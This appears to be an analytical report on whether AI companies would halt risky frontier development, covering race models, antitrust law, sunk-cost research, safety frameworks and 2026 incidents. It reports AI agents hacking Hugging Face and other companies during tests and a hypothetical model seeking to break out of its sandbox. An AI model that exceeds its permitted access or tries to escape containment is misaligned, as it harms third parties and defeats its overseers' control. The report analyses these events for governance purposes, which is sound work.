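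Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) surveyed 272 experts for *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*. On average, the experts estimated a 16.6% chance that AI competition would cause catastrophic harm within five years if precautions stayed as they were. A loss of more than $100 billion counted as catastrophic. A director can use the figure as a rough guide but not as a measured accident rate, because it averages personal judgements.

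### What the formal models add

Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman's *Racing to the Precipice* (2016) describes a race that only one team can win. Each of n teams has a capability drawn at random between 0 and μ, and chooses a safety level s between 0 and 1. The team with the highest capability minus safety wins, so precautions slow a team down. The winner's AI works safely with probability s, and otherwise causes a disaster that leaves every team with a payoff of 0. If the AI is safe, the winner gets 1 and every other team gets 1 − e, where e is the teams' "enmity", or how much they mind losing to one another.

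Suppose the teams choose before learning anyone's capability, including their own. A team that cuts its safety level slightly, by δ, raises its chance of winning by δ/μ, and winning is worth es more to it than losing. It also makes its own AI more dangerous by δ, which matters in the one case in n where it would have won anyway. The gain and the loss balance when

s = μ / (ne)

or at complete safety, if the formula gives more than 1. With μ = 1 and e = 1, two teams choose a safety level of one half, which means a 50% chance of disaster. Five teams would raise that to 80%. If two teams minded losing only half as much, they would choose complete safety.

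Information can make this race more dangerous. When two teams each know their own capability, or both teams' capabilities, the same values of μ and e give a two-in-three chance of disaster. A leader that knows a rival is close behind can add only a little safety before the rival overtakes it.

In Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman's model, each team chooses once and cannot react to what the others do. In *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) let two firms change speed or pause at any time, and ask when profit alone would make them slow down. In their model, safety knowledge advances at a fixed rate, more slowly than the firms can develop AI. Once the leading firm gets ahead of safety knowledge, both firms risk a disaster that would permanently end their profits, and the risk can rise as the gap widens. A firm's profits grow with its own capability and shrink with its rival's,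 but both firms earn more when both make progress.

Suppose both firms' profits grow by 20% a year when they race, and safety advances half as fast as they do. If both slow down to match safety, their profits grow by 10% a year without any risk. Since racing adds another 10 percentage points of growth, slowing down would leave both better off only if racing carried a constant risk of disaster above 10% a year. At a lower risk, both firms would lose money by agreeing to slow down, even if they both kept the agreement.

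Fudenberg and Koh find that the firms race when the risk is low. When the risk is high, the only equilibrium (a set of strategies that neither firm gains by abandoning) is pacing, where firms hold back to let safety catch up. For risks in between, both racing and pacing are possible, so the outcome can depend on what each firm expects the other to do. Faster safety progress and more patient owners favour pacing.

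The danger in this model depends on the firm that is ahead, so a leader can reduce the risk by pausing, at least until its rival catches up. A firm that is level with a determined racer cannot, because the racer pushes the frontier forward anyway. Fudenberg and Koh also assume that firms care only about their own lost profits. Pacing would be easier to sustain if owners had to pay for more of the harm to others, which gives lawmakers another reason to address limited liability.

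Competition can make firms safer. Tsoy (2026), in *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment*, models one AI supplier whose business customers compete with each other, such as travel agencies that use its AI in their chatbots. The supplier first chooses how much safety training to pay for. The agencies then negotiate their fees, buy extra safety training and decide how much to sell. When a chatbot gives a traveller bad legal advice, the agency bears the cost. An agency with fewer such accidents can take business from the others, so the agencies generally spend more on safety than would maximise their combined profits.

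The supplier may spend too little on safety, because its work benefits every agency but it recovers only part of that benefit in fees. If it could recover half, it would not spend 60 on training worth 100 to its customers. Tsoy finds that a legal minimum raises safety spending, though a strict one could slow adoption or drive the supplier out of the market. He leaves out catastrophes and focuses on a single AI supplier, so his results don't contradict the models of a race.

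### The assumptions that decide the answer

Whether a firm stops depends heavily on whether a disaster would ruin every firm or only the one that caused it. Suppose each firm that races has its own chance, q, of causing a disaster. If any disaster destroys both firms, Larkfield gets 100(1 − q)² by racing against Denholm and 40(1 − q) by stopping, so it stops only if q exceeds 60%. If a disaster ruins only the firm responsible and leaves the whole market, worth 160, to the other, Larkfield stops once q exceeds one third, because stopping then gives it a chance to inherit Denholm's customers.

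Real disasters probably fall between these cases. Anthropic warns in its registration statement that "a significant safety incident involving any frontier AI" could damage the whole industry's reputation and bring sweeping regulation, according to Boston 25 News' *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include blowback from runaway AI*. But the firm responsible would also face the lawsuits and lose the most trust.

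The models seem to conflict on whether firms should be able to see what their rivals are doing. Information raises the danger in *Racing to the Precipice*, while Fudenberg and Koh find that firms struggle to sustain pacing when they can hide new capabilities until release, because a firm can then build a larger lead before its rival responds. The difference comes mostly from what firms can do with the information. A team that chooses once can use it only to decide how many precautions to drop, whereas a firm that can change speed can match a rival's restraint and respond to cheating. A regulator who wants firms to slow down together should therefore make sure that the firms can check whether their rivals are still training, including on models kept inside the company.

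Each additional firm also makes stopping alone less useful. Open models, which anyone can download and modify, trail closed ones by about four months on average, according to an estimate by the research institute Epoch AI cited in TechCentral.ie's *Anthropic's record IPO faces some big questions*. A leading company that halted for two months would therefore keep some of its advantage. If Anthropic, OpenAI and Google all stopped for six months and nobody else did, developers of open models could overtake them.

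### What falling behind would cost Anthropic

Anthropic tells investors that its precautions "could slow our capability gains relative to competitors" that do not adopt similar ones, according to TechCentral.ie. An earlier draft of the prospectus called a "continuous and overlapping cadence" of new models necessary to remain competitive, according to The Indian Express' *$2 trillion valuation, catastrophic AI risks*. Mowshowitz reads the public filing as saying that Anthropic will not slow frontier AI development on its own, and that it will lose to its rivals unless it achieves recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems.

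Companies list risks partly to protect themselves from lawsuits by disappointed shareholders. A warning that Anthropic could lose business by being cautious is therefore weak evidence of how much it would lose.

More than 80% of Anthropic's revenue in its latest quarter came from models less than six months old, TechCentral.ie reports, which suggests that missing a release would be expensive. But many customers might have kept using an older Claude model during a halt, so Anthropic wouldn't have lost all of that revenue. Nearly a quarter of its 2025 revenue came from two customers without long-term contracts, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Anthropic warns of AI’s ‘existential risk’ to humans in its IPO filing* (2026).

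Falling behind for a few months may still cost much less than the 60 that Larkfield loses in the example. Anthropic's revenue grew 45% in the third quarter of 2026, even though, as Mowshowitz notes, its models had lagged competitors' for a while. Revenue might have grown faster with better models, and a year-long halt could do much more damage. But a director who hears that a two-month delay would be fatal should ask for the sales forecast behind that claim.

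### The appeals to slow down together

Anthropic has said for some time that it would rather slow down with other developers than alone. TechTrenches' *Anthropic Kept Every Promise It Could Afford* reports that its chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, said the company weakened its pledge to pause because unilateral commitments no longer made sense "if competitors are blazing ahead". In June 2026 the company wrote that an effective slowdown would "likely be a good thing", but warned against one that let the least cautious developers catch up, according to Wealth Professional's *Why would an AI company headed for an IPO*.

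In an essay published in September, *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei called for outside evaluators working inside AI companies, coordination between the companies, and cooperation between countries. OpenAI's Altman, xAI's Musk and Google DeepMind's Hassabis soon voiced support. Anthropic has committed to accepting the evaluators whatever its rivals do, but the rest of the plan depends on the others.

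The chief executives give up very little by making these endorsements. In the example, Larkfield gains if both firms stop and gains more if only Denholm does, so even an executive who meant to cheat would praise a joint slowdown. Public support might still change behaviour if the risk is in Fudenberg and Koh's middle range, where each firm races or holds back depending on what it expects the other to do.

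More than 1,300 computer scientists signed *Pacing the Frontier*, an open letter asking the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools for pacing AI. These tools could help solve the problem of hidden capabilities if they let companies and governments confirm that a developer has slowed down.

An action that requires sacrifice is better evidence of a company's willingness to stop than an endorsement is. PYMNTS's *OpenAI Slams the Brakes as Meta Floors the Gas* reported that OpenAI paused training for two weeks in August without waiting for its rivals, and also kept its largest planned run on hold. This counts against the simplest version of the race argument, in which no company ever stops first. But OpenAI was responding to the Hugging Face incident, and a repeat would have hurt OpenAI more than its competitors, so the pause doesn't show that it would stop alone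 over a danger that all developers share.

### Telling a real constraint from an excuse

A company can be right that its rivals would go ahead anyway and still be using that as an excuse. At the lower risks, Larkfield is right that Denholm will race, but that isn't why Larkfield races, because it would profit even more from racing if Denholm stopped. A firm that really wants to escape the dilemma should be willing to accept binding limits that also apply to its rivals.

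One test is whether the firm supports enforceable limits that would apply to its own next model. *What could be more topical on the EAF*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, summarises a critic's claim that Anthropic's leaders lobbied against strong regulation. If that is right, it weakens their argument that only competition stops them from doing more. But a company may oppose a particular bill because it is badly drafted, so critics should also look at what it proposed instead. Support for regulation can also be self-serving, since established companies can often afford compliance more easily than new ones.

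The effect of a halt also depends on the firm's position in the race. A leader helps to set the pace, so its halt could reduce the danger for as long as its lead lasts, whereas a follower can plausibly say that its halt would change little. If a company argues that it must keep up when it is behind, and later that it must protect its lead when it is ahead, competition is probably not its only reason for continuing.

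CNA's *Anthropic points to AI dangers, soaring sales in IPO filing* describes a common belief among Anthropic's researchers that AI needs "a safe pair of hands". For this argument to hold, Anthropic must be safer than its rivals, the rivals must be likely to build the technology at about the same time even without Anthropic, and Anthropic's releases must not make them hurry. Outsiders can check the last condition by looking at whether rivals brought launches forward or shortened testing after Anthropic released a model.

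Some precautions, such as warning other developers about a fault, would give rivals little advantage, so a firm that neglects them can't blame competition. Neglect of safety research is harder to judge because the research uses computers and staff that could otherwise improve the product. Anthropic said that 6% of its computing for AI research went to safety in a sample week in July, according to The Indian Express. A single week doesn't show whether competition is reducing that share, but comparing quarterly figures with the dates of rivals' launches could.

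As a public benefit corporation, Anthropic must balance its shareholders' financial interests with its public purpose and the interests of people its conduct affects. Company law therefore does not force it to match its rivals whatever the consequences. Its directors can defend a halt that loses money, though they may not want to.

### What competition law allows

Competitors who agree to slow down may break the law. Section 1 of the US Sherman Act prohibits agreements that unreasonably restrain trade, and courts are especially suspicious when competitors agree to limit what they produce. Businesses and consumers who lose money from an illegal agreement can sue for three times their losses.

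A sincere concern for safety may not be a defence. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), engineers defended a ban on competitive bidding by arguing that price competition would lead to dangerous buildings. The Supreme Court rejected the argument because it depended on the assumption that competition itself was harmful, which the Court said only Congress could decide. AI companies that jointly delayed a model because racing was dangerous would risk losing for the same reason. They could argue that the delay gave customers a safer product, but no court appears to have ruled on such a pause.

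Regulators also have good reason to distrust companies that slow down together. In 1969 the US Justice Department accused the big American carmakers of agreeing to hold back pollution controls, and the companies settled without admitting it. In 2021 the European Commission fined Volkswagen and BMW €875 million for agreeing with Daimler not to compete on cleaning diesel exhaust beyond what the law required. An overly broad antitrust exemption for AI safety could protect the same kind of conduct.

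Larkfield can legally stop on its own, or slow down because it sees Denholm slowing down, as long as the two have not agreed to do so. The restraint in Fudenberg and Koh's model could therefore be lawful. A public offer to stop if Denholm does is riskier, because the Federal Trade Commission has treated an invitation to collude as illegal even when nobody accepted it. A company might avoid making a precise offer for this reason, so the lack of one is not proof of bad faith.

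The companies can safely lobby together for a law that slows them all down, since American courts protect joint petitions to the government. They can also ask the Justice Department whether it would challenge a particular plan, though a favourable answer doesn't stop private lawsuits. The Defense Production Act offers stronger protection because it gives companies a defence against antitrust claims over voluntary agreements that the government has approved and supervises. Before companies relied on it for an AI halt, their lawyers would have to establish that the halt met the Act's national defence purposes.

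Congress could also write a narrow exemption that covers the training and release of specified models for a fixed period and forbids any discussion of prices or customers. An outside body could check compliance so that competitors don't have to show each other their plans. Fudenberg and Koh note that critics warn government intervention could mainly protect established firms. To reduce that danger, Congress could require a new finding of risk before each renewal and let smaller developers challenge it.

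## Allowing for the pull of money already spent

Many people count money already spent as a reason to continue a risky project, although it isn't a real reason in the way that a firm's debts or rivals can be. Researchers use the term "escalation of commitment" for putting more into a failing course of action because of what has already been put in. If this happens at AI companies, managers will take the same danger sign less seriously late in an expensive project than at the start.

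### What the first experiments found

In *Knee-Deep in the Big Muddy*, Staw (1976) asked 240 business students to act as a company's financial officer. Some students chose which of the company's two divisions would get $10 million, and the rest read that another officer had chosen. The students then saw five years of results, in which the funded division had either recovered or kept declining. They then divided another $20 million between the two divisions.

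Students who had picked a division that then declined gave it about $13 million. In the other three groups, the division that had received the first $10 million got between $8 million and $9.5 million. Staw attributed the difference to self-justification, in which people put more money into a failing choice to show that they were right to make it.

A simpler explanation is that students who picked a division presumably liked it better, while many of the others inherited one they would not have picked. In *Preference-Based Escalation* (2009), Stefan Schulz-Hardt, Birga Thurow-Kröning and Dieter Frey found that the effect of responsibility largely disappeared once they took these preferences into account.

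*The Psychology of Sunk Cost* (Arkes and Blumer, 1985) tested the effect of the amount paid. A university theatre sold season tickets, in random order, at the full price of $15 or at a discount of $2 or $7. Over the first five plays, the 18 buyers who paid full price used an average of 4.11 tickets each, and the 36 who got a discount used about 3.3. Over the last five plays, the groups did not differ significantly.

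This famous result is fragile. The study had only 54 buyers, and the early differences just passed a one-tailed test, which counts only effects in the predicted direction. They would have failed the more usual two-tailed test at the same 5% level. An AI company pays for a long project as it goes, so some of the spending is always recent, and the fading of the effect offers little reassurance.

A questionnaire produced a much larger difference. Arkes and Blumer asked students to imagine running an airline that had completed 90% of a $10 million project to build a plane invisible to radar when a rival began selling a better one. Of 48 students, 41 said they would pay for the last 10%. Only 10 of 60 students in another group, whose airline had spent nothing, said they would put $1 million into such a plane.

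The second group might have expected a $1 million plane to be poor, so Arkes and Blumer asked another 60 students about a $10 million plane, and again only 10 agreed. But starting a plane for $10 million is a worse deal than finishing one for $1 million. Students could therefore have refused either plane for a sensible reason, though the reason would differ.

Students who had already spent money on the plane put its chance of financial success at 41% on average, while the others put it at 34%. A manager could therefore compare future gains and losses correctly and still get the wrong answer, because past spending had made the forecast too optimistic. A director who hears that a late project passes the test should ask who made the forecast.

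Arkes and Blumer asked students to choose between two ski trips they had already paid for, a more expensive one and a cheaper one they expected to enjoy more. About a third chose the more expensive trip, and the share was about the same in an economics class that had covered sunk costs that semester. Reminding Larkfield's executives to ignore past spending is therefore unlikely to be enough.

Prospect theory, a psychological account of how people judge gains and losses, offers one explanation. Each further dollar lost hurts less than the one before. Suppose the pain of a loss grows with its square root. Larkfield's chief executive has lost $700 million and can spend another $100 million for a chance of getting all $800 million back. To break even on average, she needs a chance of at least 12.5%. But losing $800 million hurts only about 7% more than losing $700 million, so she will accept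 a chance as low as 6.5%.

Some people have tried to exploit the pull of money already spent. Arkes and Blumer quote a nuclear industry executive who wanted to get more plants under construction before opponents noticed, thinking nobody would then abandon them. A regulator who expects AI companies to try this should review a data centre or training run before the company has spent most of the money on it.

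### How well the results have held up

Attempts to repeat Staw's experiment have mostly found a weaker effect or none. Singer and Singer (1986), in *Individual Differences and the Escalation of Commitment Paradigm*, reran the condition in which participants choose a division that then fails. They found no escalation, and some participants moved money away from the failing division. Michał Białek, Michał Węgrzyn and Ethan Meyers, in *Economics and Business Review* (2021), tested 365 Polish speakers and found that participants gave more to the successful division, regardless of who had made the first choice. Unlike Staw, Białek and his colleagues did not ask participants to justify their first choice in writing, which might have weakened the sense of responsibility.

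*A Replication and Extension of Three Studies Investigating Escalation of Commitment* (Dhanda, Ziano and colleagues, 2025) followed Staw's materials closely with 400 online participants. Those who had chosen a failing division gave it $8.4 million on average, and those who had inherited one gave it $7.0 million. But participants also gave more to a successful division if they had chosen it, $11.5 million against $9.0 million. People seem to have favoured their own choices whether or not those choices were failing, and they put most of the new money into the other division when theirs was doing badly. Dhanda and colleagues call this partial support.

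Studies that use imaginary money may also exaggerate the effect. In *Sunk cost in investment decisions*, Negrini, Riedl and Wibral (2020) had participants make an investment and then decide whether to add to it, and did not find the usual sunk-cost bias. According to Białek and colleagues, the same people showed the bias in hypothetical stories but the reverse in the investment task.

The broadest summary is *Cleaning Up the Big Muddy* (2012), a meta-analysis by Dustin Sleesman and three colleagues. Across the studies it combined, both personal responsibility and sunk costs were associated with more escalation on average. That average was probably too high, because researchers who saw no effect may have been less likely to publish, and the large replications came later. Some people escalate in some situations, but a director shouldn't assume that every manager of a late project is doing it.

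### Evidence from company takeovers

Outside the laboratory, it is hard to tell the effect of past spending from the effect of the quality of what the money bought. For example, professional basketball teams give more playing time to players they picked early in the draft. They may be trying to justify the pick, or they may have thought those players were better and been slow to change their minds. Similarly, an AI company that persists with its most expensive model may have spent the most on it because it was the most promising.

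*In Too Deep* (Guenzel, 2025) studies takeovers in which the buyer pays with a fixed number of its own shares, so luck can change the price after the buyer has committed itself. Suppose the buyer agrees to hand over one million shares worth $100 each. If a rising stock market lifts them to $108.50 before the deal closes, the business costs $108.5 million instead of $100 million. The extra $8.5 million doesn't reflect a better business or higher hopes on the buyer's part.

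Guenzel used only the part of the price change that came from the market as a whole, because an acquirer's own shares might rise on good news about the deal. He then compared American takeovers from the same year to see whether the buyers later sold the businesses. When the market return was at the 75th percentile rather than the 25th, a gap of 8.5 percentage points, the rate at which buyers sold the businesses was 8% to 9% lower, so about 91 or 92 sold in a given year for every 100 who would otherwise have done so.

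A rising market might also improve the business or the buyer's finances, which would be a sensible reason to keep the business. Guenzel therefore looked at market movements that couldn't change what the buyer paid, either because the deal had already closed or because its price was fixed in dollars. These movements didn't predict whether buyers later sold the business, which suggests that the market mattered only when it changed the price.

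The effect fell by 30% to 50% after the chief executive who had made the deal left, and it was weaker in firms that were short of money. AI companies with large cash reserves and long-serving founders therefore seem more exposed to it.

This is the best evidence that past costs influence real companies, but it comes from ordinary business disappointments. A firm may get nothing for halting a dangerous model, whereas a firm that sells a business gets paid for it and the buyer keeps it running. Guenzel also couldn't measure precisely how much the delayed sales cost shareholders, and his estimate can't be scaled up to an AI project that has gone 50% over budget.

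### Sensible reasons to persist, and selfish ones

R. Preston McAfee, Hugo Mialon and Sue Mialon argued in *Do Sunk Costs Matter?* (2010) that it can be rational to consider past spending. Past work can provide information. For example, an engineer who knows that one of ten components is faulty, and has cleared nine, should check the tenth. A firm may also want a reputation for finishing what it starts, so that suppliers and staff will commit themselves to its next project. And a firm that has used up most of its money or time may not have enough left to try an alternative.

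The amount an AI company has already spent can also be evidence in favour of stopping. Larkfield's $700 million bought a more capable model, which is more likely to be able to break out of a sandbox, so the spending can be a reason to take the tester's report more seriously.

McAfee and his colleagues' argument about information can't explain Guenzel's result, because a market rise gives the buyer no information about the business it has agreed to buy. The argument could well explain many other cases that look like escalation. A manager who appeals to past work should be able to say what the company learned from it, or how much it reduced the work that remains.

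Persisting can also be rational for a manager even when it harms the firm. In *Escalation Errors and the Sunk Cost Effect* (1989), Chandra Kanodia, Robert Bushman and John Dickhaut modelled managers who learn privately that a project they chose is failing. Switching projects would reveal the bad choice and lower other people's opinion of their ability, so they carry on.

Suppose half of all executives are skilled. A skilled one picks a good project 90% of the time, and an unskilled one 50% of the time. If Larkfield's chief executive admits that her project was a bad choice, the board should lower its estimate that she is skilled from 50% to about 17%. She may prefer to say nothing and continue, hoping the project recovers. If the board receives the test results directly, she has much less to gain by continuing, because the board will already know.

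Outsiders may reward persistence too. *Staying the course* (Dorison, Umphres and Lerner, 2021) reports three experiments with 3,888 participants, which found that people trust decision-makers who escalate their commitment. An executive who abandons a model may therefore look unreliable, even to people who would have been safer without it. But Guenzel found little sign of career worries in his data. The effect was no stronger among younger chief executives, who have more of their careers to protect, and it was larger among those who seemed less sophisticated, so he favours a psychological explanation.

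### How a warning becomes normal

People can also continue because they no longer see a danger sign as one. Diane Vaughan's *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996) is the classic account. Rubber O-rings sealed the joints of the space shuttle's booster rockets. The designers did not expect hot gas to damage the rings, but engineers found damage after the second flight, in 1981. They studied it, concluded that the rings had enough safety margin, and accepted the damage. When worse damage appeared on later flights, they compared it with what they had already accepted.

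Vaughan called this the normalisation of deviance. She concluded that managers had mostly followed the safety rules, although she had expected to find them knowingly breaking rules to keep to a schedule. In her view, pressure to fly and information scattered across departments had gradually changed what everyone regarded as safe.

On the evening before the space shuttle Challenger launched in January 1986, engineers at Morton Thiokol, which made the boosters, advised against flying in the cold. NASA managers challenged their evidence, and Thiokol's managers withdrew the advice. The shuttle broke apart the next day, killing all seven people on board.

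Twenty-four successful flights were weak evidence of safety, though they had made the risk look small. If every flight had a 4% chance of disaster, 24 in a row would still succeed 38% of the time. The discussion that evening had also concentrated on flights with damaged rings, which hid the effect of temperature. When the presidential commission that investigated the accident looked at all the flights, it found damage on all four launches at 63°F or below, but on only three of the 20 at 66°F or above. Larkfield's tester should report the 196 quiet runs along with the four alarming ones, and say what differed between them.

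Critics think Vaughan let the managers off too lightly. Charles Perrow, a sociologist who studied accidents, objected that her emphasis on culture obscured the use of power, since managers had overruled engineers who understood the danger. One of those engineers, Roger Boisjoly, had warned in a memo six months earlier that the joint could cause a loss of life, so the risk had clearly not become normal to him. A company whose managers overrule engineers like Boisjoly needs to give engineers the authority to stop a launch, whereas a company with the problem Vaughan describes needs outsiders who haven't grown used to the fault.

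Both problems could exist in the same company. After the shuttle Columbia broke up in 2003, investigators found that NASA had come to accept damage from falling foam in much the way Vaughan had described, though she contributed to their report, so it isn't an independent test of her theory. The problem isn't unique to NASA. Kroll and colleagues cite the Therac-25, a radiation machine that killed and injured patients in the 1980s. Overconfidence in the design and poor risk assessment led people to discount incidents repeatedly.

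At Larkfield, the model looked for a way out in 2% of runs. If the company lets each new model exceed the last accepted rate by half, it will be accepting a rate of about 10% after four more models, without ever approving a large increase. Reviewers can prevent this by comparing every result with the original limit and recording who agreed to change that limit.

### Remedies that experiments have tested

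In *Pulling the Plug to Stop the New Product Drain* (1997), William Boulding, Ruskin Morgan and Richard Staelin tested ways to get managers to drop a failing new product. Better information at the time of the decision did not reduce the managers' commitment. Decisions improved when managers had committed in advance to a fixed stopping rule, or when a new person made the decision.

Simonson and Staw (1992), in *Deescalation Strategies*, compared several remedies. It helped to set a minimum target in advance, to make failure less threatening to the decision-maker, and to judge people on how they decided rather than on the outcome. Larkfield's board could use all three by writing down, before training starts, which result would trigger a halt, and by promising not to cut the chief executive's bonus for a halt made in good faith. Developers' own stopping rules may still not hold under pressure.

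The evidence that a fresh decision-maker helps is less consistent. Barton, Duchon and Dunegan tested the idea in a working organisation and found only conditional support for separating the first decision from later ones. In 2022, Thomas Schultze and Schulz-Hardt tested whether changing the person responsible reduces escalation. FORRT's *Knee-deep in the big muddy*, a record of attempts to replicate Staw, lists their result as mixed. Guenzel's result also suggests that a new decision-maker helps only partly, since at least half of the effect remained after the chief executive left.

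If a preference for the project causes much of the problem, a new decision-maker will help only if they didn't already favour it. A better choice than an executive who argued for Larkfield's model and then inherited it would be a director who took no part in approving it and whose pay doesn't depend on its launch, with a technical adviser to explain the tests.

A remedy that makes stopping easier can also make people stop too soon. *Exploring the determinants of reinvestment decisions* (2023) treats abandoning a successful course too early as a costly error too. In two experiments with innovation managers, Nickel, Schuhmacher and Kuester found that launching a bad product and dropping a good one affect later decisions differently. A board should therefore know which of these mistakes its executives are still thinking about.

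### What would show a sunk-cost effect at an AI developer

None of these studies examined AI developers, and the known AI cases are hard to interpret. OpenAI held back GPT-6.1 Astra after paying to train it, so past spending doesn't always lead a company to go ahead. But nobody outside the company can say whether it would have acted sooner if the model had cost less.

Comparing how often companies halt projects early and late won't show whether money already spent influences them, because a late project also costs less to finish and is closer to earning money. For each danger sign, an investigator would need a record of the amount already spent, the remaining cost of the project, any cancellation payments, the forecast of revenue and harm made before the sign appeared, and the decision. The record should also show whether the person who made the decision had earlier approved the project.

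The investigator would then look for differences in past cost that have nothing to do with a model's prospects. Suppose two Larkfield models each need another $100 million and have the same expected value and risks. One has cost $300 million, and the other $400 million because faulty chips forced the team to repeat some of the work. If managers regularly continue models like the second but halt models like the first, they are probably counting sunk costs. If they treat both alike, the decision to continue may be sound for the firm, though it could still be bad for everybody else.

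Frontier developers train too few large models for this comparison. An investigator would need nearly 400 decisions in each group just to detect a fall in the halt rate from 50% to 40%. Smaller training runs and internal experiments could supply that many decisions if companies kept the records and let outsiders see them.

A company could also run an experiment on its own reviewers. It would give all of them the same test results and forecasts, but tell only a randomly chosen half how much the project had already cost. If that half recommended halting less often, the company would have good evidence of a sunk-cost effect and could leave past costs out of future reviews.

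## Setting conditions for stopping, and whether they held in 2026

With a safety framework, a developer can decide when to stop before anyone has a reason to argue about it. A complete framework names a dangerous ability (the capability threshold), a test for it, the safeguards that a model with that ability needs, and the person who decides. The developer also promises to stop if those safeguards are missing.

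Suppose Larkfield sets its threshold at a model that can break into well-defended company networks unaided. It builds 50 practice networks and counts the threshold as crossed if the model gets into five. Its framework allows it to train such a model only in an isolated data centre, under a monitor that can shut the model down. The head of security decides whether both are ready, and if either isn't, training stops. A chief executive who wants to continue can still argue that the practice networks were too easy, that a half-finished monitor is good enough, or that the threshold should have been ten networks. She can also overrule the head of security or rewrite the framework.

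### Anthropic's promise to pause

Anthropic published its first Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023. The policy sorted models into AI Safety Levels, modelled on the levels laboratories use for dangerous germs. Anthropic promised to pause training or delay release whenever the safeguards for a model's level were inadequate for its abilities. The company would test for the next level each time effective compute (computing power adjusted for better methods) grew fourfold, and at least every three months. It said it might loosen these rules in an extreme emergency, such as a rogue state developing AI so recklessly that catastrophe was likely, and only after consulting governments.

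In version 2.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy, released in October 2024, Anthropic replaced numerical limits with more qualitative ones, according to *The Trillion-Dollar Pause*, a newsletter article critical of the company. Within a week SaferAI, an organisation that grades developers' risk management, cut Anthropic's score from 2.2 ("moderate") to 1.9 ("weak"), and a year later it cut the score to 1.7. Anthropic also reserved the right to lower its safeguards if a rival crossed the same threshold without equivalent ones, arguing that its own model would then add little to the danger.

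The policy did affect what Anthropic built. In May 2025 the company could not rule out that its new model, Claude Opus 4, would help people with basic technical training make biological or chemical weapons, so it released the model under its Level 3 safeguards. Those safeguards were ready because Anthropic had made them a condition of releasing such a model. Shortly before the release, though, Anthropic had narrowed the Level 3 security standard so that it no longer covered sophisticated insiders.

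Version 3.0 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, dated 24 February 2026, dropped the promise to pause. Anthropic replaced it with regular risk reports, outside review in certain cases, and a roadmap of safety goals that it calls ambitious but nonbinding. Semafor reported that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. Anthropic raised $30 billion that month at a valuation of $380 billion, so the change evidently didn't deter investors.

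Anthropic justified the change by pointing to its rivals. In November, Amodei (2026) wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that stopping or pausing AI development was "both infeasible and undesirable". He added that Anthropic would stop if it ever came to believe that building AI safely was impossible.

A promise to pause only with a significant lead may never take effect. American AI companies are rarely more than a few months apart, as Amodei said, according to the Associated Press story *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*, carried by WPXI. Anthropic would also judge for itself how large its lead was.

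Amodei now wants a law that would block the training or deployment of models that reach certain thresholds without matching improvements in safety. This is close to what Anthropic promised in 2023 to do on its own. Dropping a promise because rivals won't match it is consistent with then asking Congress to bind everyone.

But an earlier draft bill makes it harder to tell what the company would accept. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, a critic's account, describes the bill, which Anthropic was promoting in Congress in October. Under it, only the Commerce Department could have asked a judge to halt a model, and only over an imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage or more than 50 people killed or seriously injured. A danger sign like the one at Larkfield would rarely have met that test.

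### OpenAI's thresholds and its clause on rivals

OpenAI published a draft of its Preparedness Framework in December 2023. Under that draft, OpenAI could release a model only if its risk after safeguards was "Medium" or lower, and could develop it further only if that risk was "High" or lower. In the 2025 version, OpenAI kept only the High and Critical levels and removed persuasion from the list of dangers it tracked.

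OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) defines a model as Critical for cybersecurity if it can either find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected critical systems without human help, or plan and carry out a new kind of attack on a well-protected target when given only a broad goal. The definition gives no number for "many", so OpenAI has to use its judgement even after the tests are finished.

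The 2025 framework also says that OpenAI may adjust its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI would first confirm that the risks had changed, announce the adjustment and check that the change did not meaningfully increase the overall risk. It would also keep its own safeguards more protective than the other developer's.

This clause is reasonable in that withholding a safer model may protect hardly anyone if a dangerous one is already on sale. But it requires only that OpenAI's safeguards be slightly stronger than those of the least careful developer. Suppose Larkfield's safeguards stop 95% of attacks, and Denholm releases a similar model whose safeguards stop 50%. Larkfield could weaken its safeguards until they stopped only 60% and still have the more protective model. The requirement not to add meaningfully to overall risk might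 rule this out, but Larkfield would decide whether it did, too.

OpenAI did not cite the clause in *Path to Astra* when it explained why it was going to release its own first Critical model.

### The Hugging Face incident

OpenAI agents taking a test of hacking ability broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, and they also broke into four other services that Fortune did not name. The agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol and an internal research model, which was mainly responsible, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). OpenAI attributed the intrusion to the models' attempts to complete the test and found that its training might have reinforced some of the behaviour.

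KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model* reports that Hugging Face detected the intrusion about a week before OpenAI announced that its models were responsible. On 20 July, OpenAI shut down a service it used for training, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI*. It then stopped research in which frontier models could run code or reach the internet, and reviewed each job separately before letting it resume. The two-week pause in training was part of the same response.

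That same day, OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) disclosed an earlier halt. The company had suspended employees' access to a model built for long tasks because internal use revealed failures that its pre-release tests had missed. OpenAI used those failures to design new tests.

The framework did not require OpenAI's pause after the break-in, the year's best-known incident. It requires OpenAI to halt development only of models rated Critical, and the company had not yet given any model that rating. It later rated Astra Critical, but Astra had no part in the break-in. OpenAI paused because of what its models had done rather than because of a test of their capabilities.

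Anthropic, Meta and Google also found similar incidents. Anthropic said in a 31 August post, *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, that it had halted external cybersecurity evaluations and paused its riskier training environments for several weeks. Meta said on 5 August that its Muse model had hacked another company during a test. Its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, said in September that Meta had delayed a Muse model over safety and security concerns, ETV Bharat reported. Google disclosed in September that its Gemini model had hacked three companies in May, but KTVU's list of the year's incidents doesn't mention a halt afterwards.

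### What stopped, and what started again

None of these companies stopped everything. In late November, Exame's *Novas IAs já são poderosas demais para serem lançadas* (2026) reported that OpenAI and Anthropic had confirmed only specific measures, not a general suspension of releases.

| Danger sign | What stopped | For how long | What resumed, and on what evidence | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
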